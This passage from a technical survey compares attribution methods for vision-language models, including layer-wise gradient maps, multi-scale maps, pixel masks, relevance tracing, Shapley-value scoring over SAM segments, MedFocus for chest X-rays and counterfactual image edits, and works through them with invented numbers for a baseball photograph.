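Image encoders have a related problem, in which background patches with little content of their own attract attention. Some encoders add register tokens, which correspond to no patch and can hold general information about the image, so less of that information ends up at a misleading location. Registers may not solve the problem in a VLM, though. Li and colleagues suggest that the system prompt's tokens already act as registers, yet the maps are still noisy.

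These findings are compatible because a token can hold enough local information to show roughly where a bat is, and also enough context to make the token's exact score hard to interpret. A map that covers the right object is consistent with both findings.

Information also moves out of the visual tokens. *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) reports that most of it passes into the instruction tokens in the shallow layers. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes two stages in LLaVA models, with more general information moving first, in the lower layers. Once the word "holding" in the question carries information about the bat, the rest of the model can use it without using the visual tokens again.

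Zhang and colleagues measured when this happens by cutting off all 576 visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5 from a chosen layer onwards. Past a certain point, which they call the cliff layer, the cut no longer affected accuracy. Of the model's 32 layers, the cliff layer was layer 12 for science questions, 18 for questions about text in images and 24 for questions about whether an object is present. The visual tokens received less than 2% of the answer's attention from the third layer on but still mattered for many layers, so the share of attention is a poor measure of how much the image contributes.

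The choice of layer matters for the same reason. A map computed after the cliff can show what the visual tokens still encode, but the model no longer needs them there. LLaVA-CAM avoids relying on a single layer by producing a map for each one:

1. Add up the logits of the answer tokens.
2. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the vectors at one layer, and derive a weight for each channel, as Grad-CAM does.
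3. Arrange the weighted visual tokens in the image grid and set negative values to zero.
4. Repeat with random noise added to the photograph and average the maps.

On science questions that point to a specific object, such as a mushroom, the maps highlight that object in the early layers but scatter in the later ones. Averaging over noisy copies makes the maps steadier, but it doesn't remove Grad-CAM's assumption that a channel matters equally everywhere. Because each layer's map is rescaled separately, brightness can't be compared between layers.

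### Reading the image on several grids

A small shift of the token grid can divide the same bat differently between tokens, so a map that scores each token separately comes out fragmented. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called ERCR, which computes TAM's raw map for the photograph at full, three-quarter and half size. At half size, each visual token covers four times as much of the scene as at full size. ERCR scores the same word at each size, maps the results back onto the original image, rescales them and averages them.

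Averaging favours areas that are bright on every grid and weakens peaks that appear on only one. It can't correct an error common to all three grids. If the model's vectors over the batter's hands always encode "bat", the hands will stay bright at every grid size, whether or not the model used them.

ERCR also subtracts a map of earlier words, but it weights those words in the opposite way from TAM. For each earlier token, it compares the 50 most likely next words at that position with the 50 most likely at the target's position, and gives more weight to tokens whose list overlaps less with the target's. It does this because a closely related word may share genuine evidence with the target, which makes its map a poor estimate of interference. If "batter" has a relatedness of 0.75 and "holding" 0.25, their weights become 0.25 and 0.75. With the maps in the earlier table, the body again falls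 to zero and the bat keeps 3.3.

The weights in TAM and ERCR have opposite rationales, but the resulting maps are almost the same here because both methods average the earlier words and fit the scale to remove as much of the shared pattern as possible. Liang and colleagues report better overlap with objects than TAM, with about 20% more running time. Better overlap doesn't show which words interfere, because an object mask can't distinguish interference from evidence in the scene that the model used.

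### Optimising a mask on the pixels

A method that alters the photograph itself doesn't have to decide which token belongs to which place. Xing and colleagues extended iGOS++, an older method for image classifiers, to VLMs in this way. Let *M* be a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each location. Where *M* is 1, the photograph stays sharp, and where it is 0, a blurred copy replaces it. With *f* as the target score, the method looks for the mask that minimises

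*f*(sharp where *M* is high) − *f*(sharp where *M* is low) + penalties

The important region is the area where *M* ends up low. The method searches for a region that is both necessary and sufficient, meaning that blurring it should lower the score and keeping only that region sharp should preserve the score. The penalties discourage large or ragged masks.

The invented probabilities for the batter's photograph illustrate how this works when evidence comes from two places. The table gives the value of the expression without its penalties, so lower values are better. As before, the other clue is the stadium in the redundant and shortcut cases and the helmet in the conjunction case.

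| Region selected | Redundant clues | Conjunction | Background shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Only the bat | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only the other clue | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Both | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

The method selects both clues in the conjunction case and in the redundant case, where hiding one object at a time would miss them. In the shortcut case, the size penalty makes the stadium alone the best choice. Because the final mask covers both objects whether the clues are redundant or form a conjunction, a researcher would have to show the model each object separately to tell these two cases apart.

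The search can stop at a mask that is better than similar masks but not the best overall. Xing and colleagues make this less likely by adding a penalty that keeps the problem simple at first and then fades. They also use one mask where iGOS++ used separate masks for removing and restoring pixels. This cut the average time from 19.1 to 7.4 seconds per sample but slightly reduced quality.

Because the mask acts on pixels, it works with unusual model designs. Cambrian's four encoders all receive the same masked photograph. LLaVA-OneVision crops its input into pieces, so Xing and colleagues rewrote the cropping step to let gradients pass through it. They could then compare models, and found that changing the encoder altered the maps significantly, while using a larger language model did not.

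The method can't produce a useful map if the score is almost the same for the sharp and blurred photographs. It also assumes that blurring effectively removes the evidence, but a blurred bat may still have a recognisable colour and direction.

### Following relevance through the layers

GLIMPSE, a method from Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, combines attention with gradients and follows both through the whole language model. For each generated token, it works as follows:

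1. Compute the gradient of the token's logit with respect to every attention weight in every layer.
2. Multiply each attention weight by its gradient and keep the positive products. High attention with no effect on the logit then counts for nothing, which should suppress most attention sinks.
3. Combine the heads in each layer, giving more weight to those whose attention falls where the gradient is high.
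4. Move through the layers in order and add up the relevance that passes from position to position. Layers with larger gradients count for more, and so do later layers.

GLIMPSE produces a map for every word, then averages the maps, weighting each by the word's probability multiplied by its relevance to the question. If "bat" has a probability of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.4, and "a" has 0.8 and 0.1, the products are 0.36 and 0.08. In an average of these two maps, the map for "bat" gets 82% of the weight.

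A word can get a high weight without depending on the image. The later pieces of "Leonardo da Vinci", for example, are almost certain once the name has begun, and they are relevant to a question about the painter. Xing and colleagues' rule would leave them out. The preference for later layers is also hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' cliff layers, after which the visual tokens stop mattering. Shen's gradient term can outweigh that preference, but the preference is based on an assumption about where meaning forms in the model.

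GLIMPSE needs one backward pass for every generated token, so a long answer takes much longer to explain than a short one. *FastRM* (2024) notes that gradient-based relevance maps need a lot of time and memory for long outputs, and trains a small model to predict the maps instead. This is fast enough to show explanations as the answer is generated. But a predicted map can be wrong in places where the gradient-based map would be right.

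### Answers that follow written reasoning

Many VLMs now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A model that answers "bat" may first have written "he swings a long wooden object", and the answer can depend more directly on those words than on the photograph. In that case, a map that measures only the image's direct influence on the answer misses the image evidence behind the reasoning.

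*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which information from an officer's cap in an image reached the target through words such as "wearing" and "badge". Counting only direct contributions ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches. Following the strongest single path raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to 2nd.

Their method, VTRACE, begins with a table *W* of direct contributions from each token to each later one. It computes these from the attention weights and the vectors that attention copies between positions. Before doing so, it subtracts the average vector of all image tokens from each image token, and likewise for text, which leaves what is specific to each token. A contribution counts to the extent that it points in the same direction as the total change that attention makes to the later token. After dividing *W* by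 its largest entry, VTRACE adds up paths of every length:

*R* = γ*W* + γ²*W*² + γ³*W*³ + … = (*I* − γ*W*)⁻¹ − *I*

Here *I* is the identity matrix. *W*² covers all paths with one token in between, *W*³ covers all paths with two, and γ sets the weight given to longer paths. Information only moves forward through the text, so the series ends after a finite number of terms.

Suppose the bat's patch contributes 0.05 directly to the answer "bat", and a stadium patch contributes 0.2. The bat's patch also contributes 0.5 to "wooden", which contributes 0.6 to the answer, and 0.4 to "swings", which contributes 0.5. With γ at 1, the bat's total is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.55. The bat's patch therefore ranks above the stadium patch when indirect contributions through other words are included, even though its direct contribution is smaller.

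Multiplying contributions in this way assumes that each word passes on the same information it received. If the patch influenced the choice of "swings" but the answer took only grammatical information from that word, the product would still credit the patch. *W* also leaves out the feed-forward networks and drops negative contributions. A high rank is therefore a good reason to test a patch by removing it, but doesn't by itself show that the answer depends on the patch.

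VTRACE's score for a token includes paths that pass through it as well as paths that begin there. A patch's score can therefore include information it gathered from other patches, so the highlighted location can still differ from where the evidence came from.

VTRACE also puts image and text scores on a common scale. It measures how far the answer's log-probability falls when it hides all the image tokens, all the prompt tokens, or both. If the falls are 4, 2 and 5, the image's Shapley value is (4 + 5 − 2) / 2 = 3.5 and the text's is 1.5, so the image tokens receive 70% of the total score. This scaling shows whether the image or the question mattered more overall, but it doesn't change the order of the patches.

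### What access each method requires

LLaVA-CAM, the iGOS++ extension and GLIMPSE need gradients, so they work only on models whose weights the researcher can run. TAM, ERCR and VTRACE compute no gradients, but they read internal values that companies don't provide for closed models.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | Vectors at a chosen layer | Yes |
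| iGOS++ extension | Probabilities of the answer tokens | Yes, back to the pixels |
| GLIMPSE | All attention weights | Yes, once per generated token |
| TAM | Vectors after the last layer and the output weights | No |
| ERCR | The same as TAM, at three image sizes | No |
| VTRACE | Attention weights and the vectors that attention copies | No |
| TRACE | Probability of the first answer token | No |

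A model's internal values can be hard to get even when its weights are open. Li and colleagues had to rewrite part of the commonly used fast attention software to test attention-based methods, because it doesn't return attention weights. The same limitation affects GLIMPSE and VTRACE.

TRACE, a separate method from VTRACE, comes from *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* and treats the model as a black box. It divides the image into regions and tries many random masks that each leave the same number of regions visible. It then selects the masks that give the answer the highest probability and samples new ones that favour the regions those masks have in common. It returns the best small set of regions found within a fixed number of runs.

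If the company behind a closed model returns the probability of the chosen answer token, a researcher could cover part of the image and measure how much that probability falls. If the company returns only text, the researcher can still check whether the answer changes. That test misses drops in probability too small to change the answer, and repeating each question to estimate the probability multiplies the number of queries.

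## Scoring objects by combining maps, masks and removals

Attribution maps score tokens or pixels, but researchers usually want to make a claim about an object, such as "the answer came from the bat". A mask marks which pixels belong to the bat. Researchers can use it to measure how much of a map falls on the bat, to treat the bat as one unit when they divide the credit for an answer, or to hide the bat and see how much less likely the answer becomes. These calculations can give conflicting results for the same photograph.

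### Measuring a map inside a mask

The simplest measure is the share of a map's total that falls inside the mask, but it favours large objects. A map with the same value everywhere puts 75% of its total on an object that fills three quarters of the image. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, correct for size with the attribution ratio:

attribution ratio = mean value inside the mask / mean value in the background

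Suppose an image has 16 patches and 60% of the attribution falls inside the mask.

| | Mask of 4 patches | Mask of 12 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Share inside the mask | 60% | 60% |
| Share if the map were even | 25% | 75% |
| Mean inside | 0.6 / 4 = 0.15 | 0.6 / 12 = 0.05 |
| Mean outside | 0.4 / 12 = 0.033 | 0.4 / 4 = 0.10 |
| Attribution ratio | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The small object receives more attribution than its area would predict and the large one less, although their shares are the same. Lift, which Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used on brain scans, also corrects for size and is 2.4 for the small object and 0.8 for the large one. It can't exceed 4 for a mask that covers a quarter of the image, whereas the attribution ratio has no upper limit. If 99% of the attribution fell on the small object, the lift would be 3.96 and the ratio 297. A few images with almost no attribution outside the mask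 can therefore dominate the mean ratio, so the median is a better summary.

Ortu and colleagues used the ratio to check whether certain attention heads in Gemma3-12B point to the part of an image that contradicts common knowledge. SAM 3 masked that part in 20 randomly chosen images. The median ratio was 4.41 for the selected heads, 1.74 for gradients and 0.92 for random heads. The random heads serve as a baseline, showing that an arbitrary map doesn't favour these objects. The results varied considerably between images. The lower quartile for the selected heads was 1.09, so in about five of the 20 images they gave the object little or no more attention than the background.

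*Encoded but Unused* (2026) also divides the attention inside and outside an object by the number of tokens in each region. To look for evidence of the object itself, it enters the two densities separately into a regression rather than taking their ratio. An older measure uses the ratio of outside to inside, so lower is better. *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium* (2022) applied this measure to 4,276 ImageNet photographs with masks. The paper's own method beat the others on the ratio but came slightly behind on mean average precision, so the choice of measure can decide which map looks best.

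None of these measures works well on maps with negative values. If the bat scores +3 and a glove −2, the total is 1 and the bat's share is 300%. Errors in the map also affect the measures. When Grad-CAM highlights an animal that can't affect the network's output, a mask around that animal can still get a high ratio.

### Dividing the credit between segments

Another approach is to segment the photograph first and then calculate one score per segment. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Explain Any Concept*, join SAM to Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff between players who earned it together. SAM's masks are the players, and the payoff is the probability of the model's original answer. Let v(S) be that probability when only the segments in S are visible. With *n* segments, the Shapley value of segment *i* is

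φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain *i*. This is the average rise in probability when segment *i* appears, over all the orders in which the segments could appear.

Two clues can be ordered in only two ways. The table uses the earlier invented probabilities for the batter's photograph. The other clue is the stadium in the redundant and shortcut cases, and the helmet in the conjunction case.

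| | Rise if the bat appears first | Rise if it appears second | Bat's value | Other clue's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant clues | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Conjunction | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Background shortcut | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

When the clues are redundant, each gets 0.4, although removing either one alone changes nothing. The values always add up to the difference in probability between the full image and no image, which here is 0.8. The calculation also reveals the shortcut, because the bat gets 0. Redundant clues and a conjunction both produce an equal split, so a researcher has to look at the probabilities used to calculate the values to tell them apart.

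Computing exact values requires testing every combination of segments, so Sun and colleagues sample combinations instead, using 50,000 samples in their tests. To avoid running the full model on every sample, they train a small substitute for each image and use the full model only to produce the training examples. The substitute takes a list of which segments are visible as input, and its last layer is a frozen copy of the full model's last layer. The resulting values explain the substitute, so they are wrong wherever it behaves differently from the full model.

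Sun and colleagues' main tests used ResNet-50, an image classifier. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) adapts the idea to VLMs that return only text. Grounding DINO and SAM find the objects, and the VLM answers again for each altered image. PixelSHAP scores each new answer by its cosine similarity to the original, after a separate model has turned both into vectors. This works with closed models, but "he is holding a glove" and "he is holding a bat" may score as similar even though they are different answers to the question.

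PixelSHAP saves queries by first hiding each object on its own and then hiding only a sample of the combinations. Goldshmidt cites earlier work on text prompts that found a 92% correlation between single removals and exact Shapley values. The shortcut fails when clues are redundant, because single removals miss them.

Goldshmidt also compared ways of hiding an object. Covering its exact outline leaves a silhouette that the VLM may recognise. Covering its box hides the silhouette but also parts of neighbouring objects. A third version covers the box but leaves the other objects in it visible. The table shows how often the highest-scoring object was the one GPT-4o had named as necessary for answering the question.

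| VLM | Exact outline | Box | Box with neighbours visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.6% | 58.1% | 67.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.3% | 43.9% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 49.8% | 50.8% | 52.7% |

Always choosing the most central object would have been right 37.5% of the time. Keeping the neighbours visible helped every model, though LLaVA-1.5 gained only half a point over the exact outline. Goldshmidt interprets the commercial models' higher scores as a sign that they attend more precisely to relevant objects. That may be true, but the test measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because GPT-4o chose the objects that count as correct.

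### When segments overlap

Shapley values depend on how the photograph is divided. Suppose the segmenter splits the stadium into crowd and field, and either is enough for the answer "bat". The bat, crowd and field are now three redundant clues, and each gets a third of 0.8. The bat's score falls from 0.4 to about 0.27, although neither the photograph nor the model has changed. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) make the general point in *MorphoSHAP* that changing the units changes the explanation.

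Another difficulty is that SAM's automatic mode returns a flat list of masks, many of which overlap, with no record of which mask is part of which (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026, *ShapBPT*). SAM may return one mask for the player and another for his jersey. The calculation may then require the jersey to be present and the player absent, which is contradictory because the player's mask includes the jersey. Explain Any Concept hides every pixel of an absent segment, so the jersey disappears with the player. MorphoSHAP, which also has nested units, shows every pixel that belongs to at least one present segment, so the jersey stays.

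Both rules can misplace credit. Suppose the jersey alone raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 and the rest of the player has no effect. Under the first rule, the jersey is visible only when both masks are present, and under the second, it is visible when either is. Both rules give each mask a score of 0.4, so the player mask gets half the credit even though its pixels outside the jersey have no effect. Pixels outside every mask get no score, which is a problem if the model relied on a background that SAM left unmasked.

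Rashid and colleagues also object that Explain Any Concept segments the image once and can't refine the result. If SAM returns the player and bat as one mask, more sampling won't separate them. Their alternative, ShapBPT, builds a tree of regions from the pixels up. At each step it merges two neighbouring regions, preferring pairs with similar colours, a small area and a short outline, until one region covers the image. To explain an answer, it works back down the tree, splitting the region with the largest total value each time, until it has used a fixed number of model runs. The regions at each level never overlap, and the method can keep dividing the player until the bat is separate. But because the merging favours similar colours, a brown bat in front of a brown fence may share a region with the fence.

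A tree also allows the use of the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. If the crowd and the field are grouped as "stadium", the bat and the stadium get 0.4 each, and the stadium's credit divides into 0.2 for the crowd and 0.2 for the field. Splitting the stadium no longer lowers the bat's score, but the result now depends on the grouping. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, argue that Owen values can be unstable or misleading if the coarse and fine segments are inconsistent with each other. Their method builds the levels to be consistent.

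MorphoSHAP finds shapes without a segmenter. For each possible brightness level, it takes the connected areas that are lighter or darker than that level and fills their holes. Any two of the resulting shapes are either nested or separate. Each shape gets a size and a geometric label, so a bat might appear as a "large elongated structure". The labels allow comparisons across many images, but a shape defined by brightness need not be an object.

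Rashid and colleagues also outline a way to keep SAM. Software would paint the masks onto the image from largest to smallest, so that the jersey's mask covers part of the player's and each pixel ends up in one region. It would then merge neighbouring regions into a tree. They leave building and testing this for future work. They tested ShapBPT itself on classifiers, an object detector and an anomaly detector, none of which generates text.

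### Removing one region at a time

Removing regions singly is cheaper than calculating Shapley values and gives a result that is easier to state. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, do this with MedFocus, a method that replaces arbitrary segments with 11 named anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart. It works as follows:

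1. From 16 normal X-rays with known anatomy, choose the one that best matches the new X-ray.
2. Transfer each region to the new X-ray by unbalanced optimal transport. This treats brightness as material and looks for the cheapest way to rearrange one image into the other, where the cost of a move is the squared distance. "Unbalanced" means that the amounts don't have to match, because disease can add or remove bright areas.
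3. Draw a box around each transferred region and pass it to MedSAM, a version of SAM for medical images, which returns a cleaner mask.
4. Black out the box around that mask and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes.
5. Do the same for four pairs of regions, such as both lungs together.
6. Report the region or pair with the largest drop.

The answer stays fixed, so the model needs only one run for each region or pair. The drop for region *c* adds up the falls in log-probability over the answer's tokens:

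Δ(c) = Σₜ max(0, log P(token t | full image) − log P(token t | image without c))

The max(0, …) ignores tokens that become more likely, because Xiong and colleagues want only evidence that supports the answer.

Some answers may not depend on any one region. To detect this, MedFocus converts each drop into a ratio, r = exp(−Δ). For a one-token answer, r is the fraction of the answer's probability that remains. If r is at least 0.75 for every region and pair, MedFocus reports the whole image. The table shows invented numbers for a model that answers "yes", with a probability of 0.9, when asked about fluid around the lungs.

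| Blacked out | Probability of "yes" | Δ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Left lung | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Right lung | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Both lungs | 0.20 | 1.50 | 0.22 |

Neither lung passes the threshold when removed alone, because the other still shows fluid. They pass when removed together, so MedFocus reports both lungs. This handles redundancy within the four pairs, but not between other regions, such as a lung and the heart. Testing every combination of the 11 regions would take 2,048 runs instead of 15.

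Reporting the whole image as the evidence can be misleading. The evidence may be redundant across regions or lie outside the 11 regions, or the model may have ignored the X-ray. If a model answers "yes" to everything, the probability of that answer would drop little whatever MedFocus hid, and MedFocus would report that the model used the entire image. Checking first whether the answer changes without the X-ray would catch this.

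Long answers also pass the threshold more easily. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, and hiding a region makes half of them 1% less likely and the other half 1% more likely. The probability of the whole answer falls by only about 0.5%. But Δ counts only the falls, so it comes to 0.50 and gives a ratio of 0.61, well below 0.75. Xiong and colleagues found that MedFocus returned "no single region" much less often when models wrote out their reasoning, and suggest that reasoning leads models to use the anatomy more consistently. Small drops adding up over a longer answer could produce the same pattern.

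Large regions also have an advantage, because blacking out more of the image usually removes more evidence. In direct answers to questions from ImaGenome, one of three sources of X-rays, MedFocus selected the left lung in 75.1% of cases and the right lung in 73.5%, so it must have selected both in at least 48.6%. For answers with written reasoning, that minimum rises to 75%. Most of the questions concern the lungs, so these selections may be correct, but both lungs together are also the largest choice available.

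Xiong and colleagues checked whether any black box of the same size would have the same effect. The original answer's average probability was 0.22 after they hid the selected region and 0.57 after they hid a box of equal size elsewhere. The location therefore matters, although the comparison somewhat favors MedFocus because it selects the region with the largest of 15 drops, which would tend to exceed the drop from a single arbitrary box even if the differences were noise.

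### How the regions affect the result

Xiong and colleagues tried other models for the segmentation step of MedFocus and left the rest unchanged. They compared each reported region with the boxes that experts had drawn around the finding, using only questions where an edit inside those boxes had changed the model's answer. Precision is the share of the reported region that lies inside the experts' boxes, and recall is the share of those boxes that the region covers.

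| Source of the regions | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadZero | 7.0% | 59.7% | 9.3% |
| SAM 3 | 30.9% | 38.8% | 79.1% |
| MedSAM3 | 33.5% | 53.2% | 64.0% |
| Grounding DINO | 27.7% | 27.7% | 99.8% |
| Grounding DINO and MedSAM | 30.0% | 30.1% | 99.3% |
| Optimal transport | 36.2% | 45.7% | 71.1% |
| Optimal transport and MedSAM | 37.9% | 45.4% | 77.7% |

Grounding DINO had a recall of 99.8%, but its precision and IoU were both 27.7% because its regions contained nearly all of the correct box and extended far beyond it. Its boxes probably covered most of the chest, whatever structure the prompt named. Hiding that much of an X-ray will lower the probability of many answers, so one can learn little from the drop about where the evidence was. RadZero's regions, by contrast, usually fell inside the correct box but covered less than a tenth of it.

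MedSAM improved the results only slightly, raising the IoU by 1.7 percentage points after optimal transport and by 2.2 points after Grounding DINO. A segmenter can clean up the edges of a region, but if the box around "left lung" contains the whole chest, it has little information for finding the lung. Optimal transport avoids this problem because it starts from labelled anatomy and chest X-rays all have roughly the same layout. The method would not transfer easily to photographs of batters, which don't share a layout.

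The scores in the table measure MedFocus's final output, not the accuracy of its anatomical masks. A perfect outline of the lung would still score poorly for a small nodule, because the lung is much larger than the experts' box around the nodule. Xiong and colleagues note that smaller regions, such as individual lung zones, would help with small findings if reliable masks were available.

### Tidying a heat map with a segmenter

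Some researchers use a segmenter to replace a blurry attribution map with a clean outline. *VALE* (Natarajan and Nambiar, 2024) calculates Shapley values for an image classifier and takes the location with the highest value. It gives this point to SAM, keeps the highest-confidence mask of the three SAM returns, and has a VLM describe the masked object.

The outline depends only on the map's highest point. Suppose the highest value on the bat is 0.30 and the highest on the jersey is 0.31. SAM receives the point on the jersey and may return the whole player without the bat. The outline would be the same if the bat had 0.01 and the jersey 0.90, so only the original map shows whether two places are nearly tied.

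SAM's confidence score doesn't help, because it rates only the outline. Natarajan and Nambiar use this score instead of evaluating the masks. The written description is not independent evidence either, because their prompt to the VLM includes the classifier's label. If the classifier wrongly labels a sonar image "ship", the VLM's description starts from that wrong label.

*SAM-Sode* (Tan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses more of the map. It works with a detector of tiny bacteria photographed against electronic circuits. On these images, Grad-CAM tends to fill the whole box, while integrated gradients, which add up gradients as the image fades in from a blank one, give scattered dots. The method gives SAM 3 each high-scoring point and the detector's box. SAM 3 then segments ten random crops around the box, and the method keeps the area where all ten masks overlap.

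The method then removes points that score poorly on either of two measures: how well the box around the mask matches the annotated box, and how strongly the masked pixels contrast with their surroundings. Neither score uses the detector's response. If the detector had recognised a bacterium partly from the circuit next to it, the points on the circuit would be correct, but SAM-Sode would delete them for failing to match the bacterium. Tan and colleagues present the removal of bright spots at the corners of a box as an improvement. Removing them makes the map more plausible, but the study did not test whether the spots were false by hiding the corners and checking how the detection changed.

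People prefer maps with clean outlines. Rashid and colleagues asked 20 graduate students to rank four kinds of map by how well they explained a classifier's answer. ShapBPT's sharp-edged maps came first in 51% of rankings and Grad-CAM's in 33%, and participants said they liked the crisp presentation. They could not have known from the images which map was more faithful, so people may trust a sharp outline more than the underlying scores justify.

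It is safer to outline every candidate object with the segmenter and print the map's score next to each. If the attribution ratio is 4.5 for the bat and 4.3 for the jersey, the reader can see that the map barely distinguishes between them.

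## Controlled image edits

Blacking out a region removes evidence from a photograph, but it also adds a black shape that may affect the VLM's answer. A controlled edit is a copy of an image with only one chosen piece of evidence changed. If the VLM gives different answers for two versions of the batter's photograph that differ only in the bat, the bat caused the difference. In practice, editing tools change slightly more or less than the researcher asked for, so the main difficulty is finding out what actually changed.

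For the batter, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the evidence, here the bat, and decide what the right answer to the edited image would be.
2. Use a detector and a segmenter to get a mask of the bat.
3. Remove the bat by inpainting, which fills the masked area with generated content that fits the surroundings, or replace it with another object.
4. Check that the bat is gone and that the rest of the photograph is the same.
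5. Ask the VLM the same question in the same words and compare the two answers or their probabilities.

Replacing an object usually gives a clearer result than removing it. If a man's bat is removed from an image, "What is he holding?" has no good answer except "nothing", and almost any damage to the image could change the model's answer. If a baguette replaces the bat and the answer becomes "a baguette", the model almost certainly used the edited area. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) applies this idea to multiple-choice questions. Each edit may change only one object or attribute, and must make one particular wrong option clearly true and the original answer clearly false. The instructions also rule out tiny details and changes of viewpoint.

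### Choosing what to edit

The simplest object to edit is the one the question asks about. *KOALA* (Carragher, Rao and colleagues, 2025) automates this for three sets of image questions. Luo and colleagues cite this work as SegSub. Gemini 1.5 Flash identifies the noun the question is about, and SAM 2 masks that object in the image. Then either LaMa, an inpainting network designed for large gaps, removes the object, or Stable Diffusion, a text-guided image generator, changes its colour or shape.

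If recolouring the batter's helmet changes the answer to "What colour is the helmet?", the answer depended on the helmet. If the answer stays the same, the model may have relied on memory or the rest of the scene, or the edit may have failed. The method also can't find evidence that the question doesn't name. For example, the only noun in "What sport is this?" is "sport", which isn't an object that a segmentation model can outline.

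*V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) takes its regions from boxes that people drew for a dataset or from a detector. GPT-4o changes the property in a question, for example from "Is the object red?" to "Is the object green?" SAM masks the object inside the box, and PowerPaint, a text-guided inpainting model, changes only that area. The edits cover objects, attributes such as colour and material, and relations between objects. A changed answer therefore points to a specific property. If "yes" becomes "no" after a red car turns green, the model used the colour, since the car's shape and position are the same.

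Wang and colleagues used the edits to study where two VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, process this evidence. They copied internal vectors from the run on the original image into the run on the edited image, one layer at a time, and measured how much this restored the original answer's logit. Information about objects mattered mainly around layers 5 to 10, and information about attributes and relations around layers 9 to 15.

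A model's explanation of its answer can also determine what to edit. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) ask a VLM a question and then ask for its reasons. A language model extracts the visual features that the explanation cites, and an image editor alters them. For example, if the VLM says an object is a tennis racket because it has strings, the editor replaces the strings with a solid surface. The VLM then answers and explains again.

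The 2025 version of the test required the output to change predictably when a decisive feature was altered. This is too strict when clues are redundant. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen. Removing the headlights needn't change the answer, because the tyres and windscreen still support it. The revised test accepts an unchanged answer if the remaining evidence supports it and the new explanation no longer cites the headlights.

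A language model judges whether the new answer and the new explanation each fit the edit, scoring each 0 or 1. The consistency score is the product of the two. On 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations, the average ranged from 0.44 for Gemma3-27B to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models updated their answers more often than their explanations, so some gave a suitable new answer while still citing evidence the edit had removed.

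The choice of judge affects these scores considerably. In the 2025 study, changing the language model that extracted the features and judged the results lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 0.67 to 0.56, while changing the image editor moved it by at most 0.03. In the 2026 study, two human annotators agreed on 88 of 100 edits, and the judge matched them on 83 of those 88.

Ding and colleagues treat failing the test as evidence against an explanation, and passing it as showing only that the test found no inconsistency. A changed answer shows that the model responds to the feature it cited, but not that the explanation describes how the model reached its answer. For example, a model could recognise a racket from the court and then cite the racket's strings.

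### Choosing by gradient

An older method used gradients to choose what to remove. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, worked with a model that received one vector per detected object instead of visual tokens. Their score for object *i* is the sum of the entries of a gradient:

s(a, vᵢ) = Σ_d ∂P(a) / ∂vᵢ,d

Here P(a) is the probability of the correct answer, and vᵢ,d is entry *d* of the object's vector. Chen and colleagues call this a modified Grad-CAM, but unlike Grad-CAM it doesn't multiply the gradient by the features. It estimates how much P(a) would change if every entry of the vector rose by the same small amount, which is different from removing the object. Suppose an object's vector is (2, 0) and its gradient is (0.1, −0.1). The score is 0, although setting the vector to zero would lower P(a) by about 0.2.

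Before computing the scores, the method keeps only the objects whose names resemble the nouns in the question and answer. After scoring them, it uses softmax to convert the scores into shares and removes the highest-scoring objects until their combined share exceeds 0.65. With scores of 1.0 for the bat, 0.2 for the helmet and 0 for the jersey, the shares are 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, so the method removes both the bat and the helmet. If all the scores are close to zero, the shares are almost equal, and the method removes about two thirds of the listed objects whether or not any of them matters.

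If removing the objects selected by the gradient changes the answer, those objects were necessary for it. But Chen and colleagues used the altered examples for training rather than testing. They ran the model on the selected objects alone and removed any answers it predicted from the list of correct answers. They then trained it on the remaining objects with the shortened list. In an example about a green tie, the new label for the image without the tie is in effect "not green". After this training, the model changes its answer partly because it has learned to do so when objects are missing.

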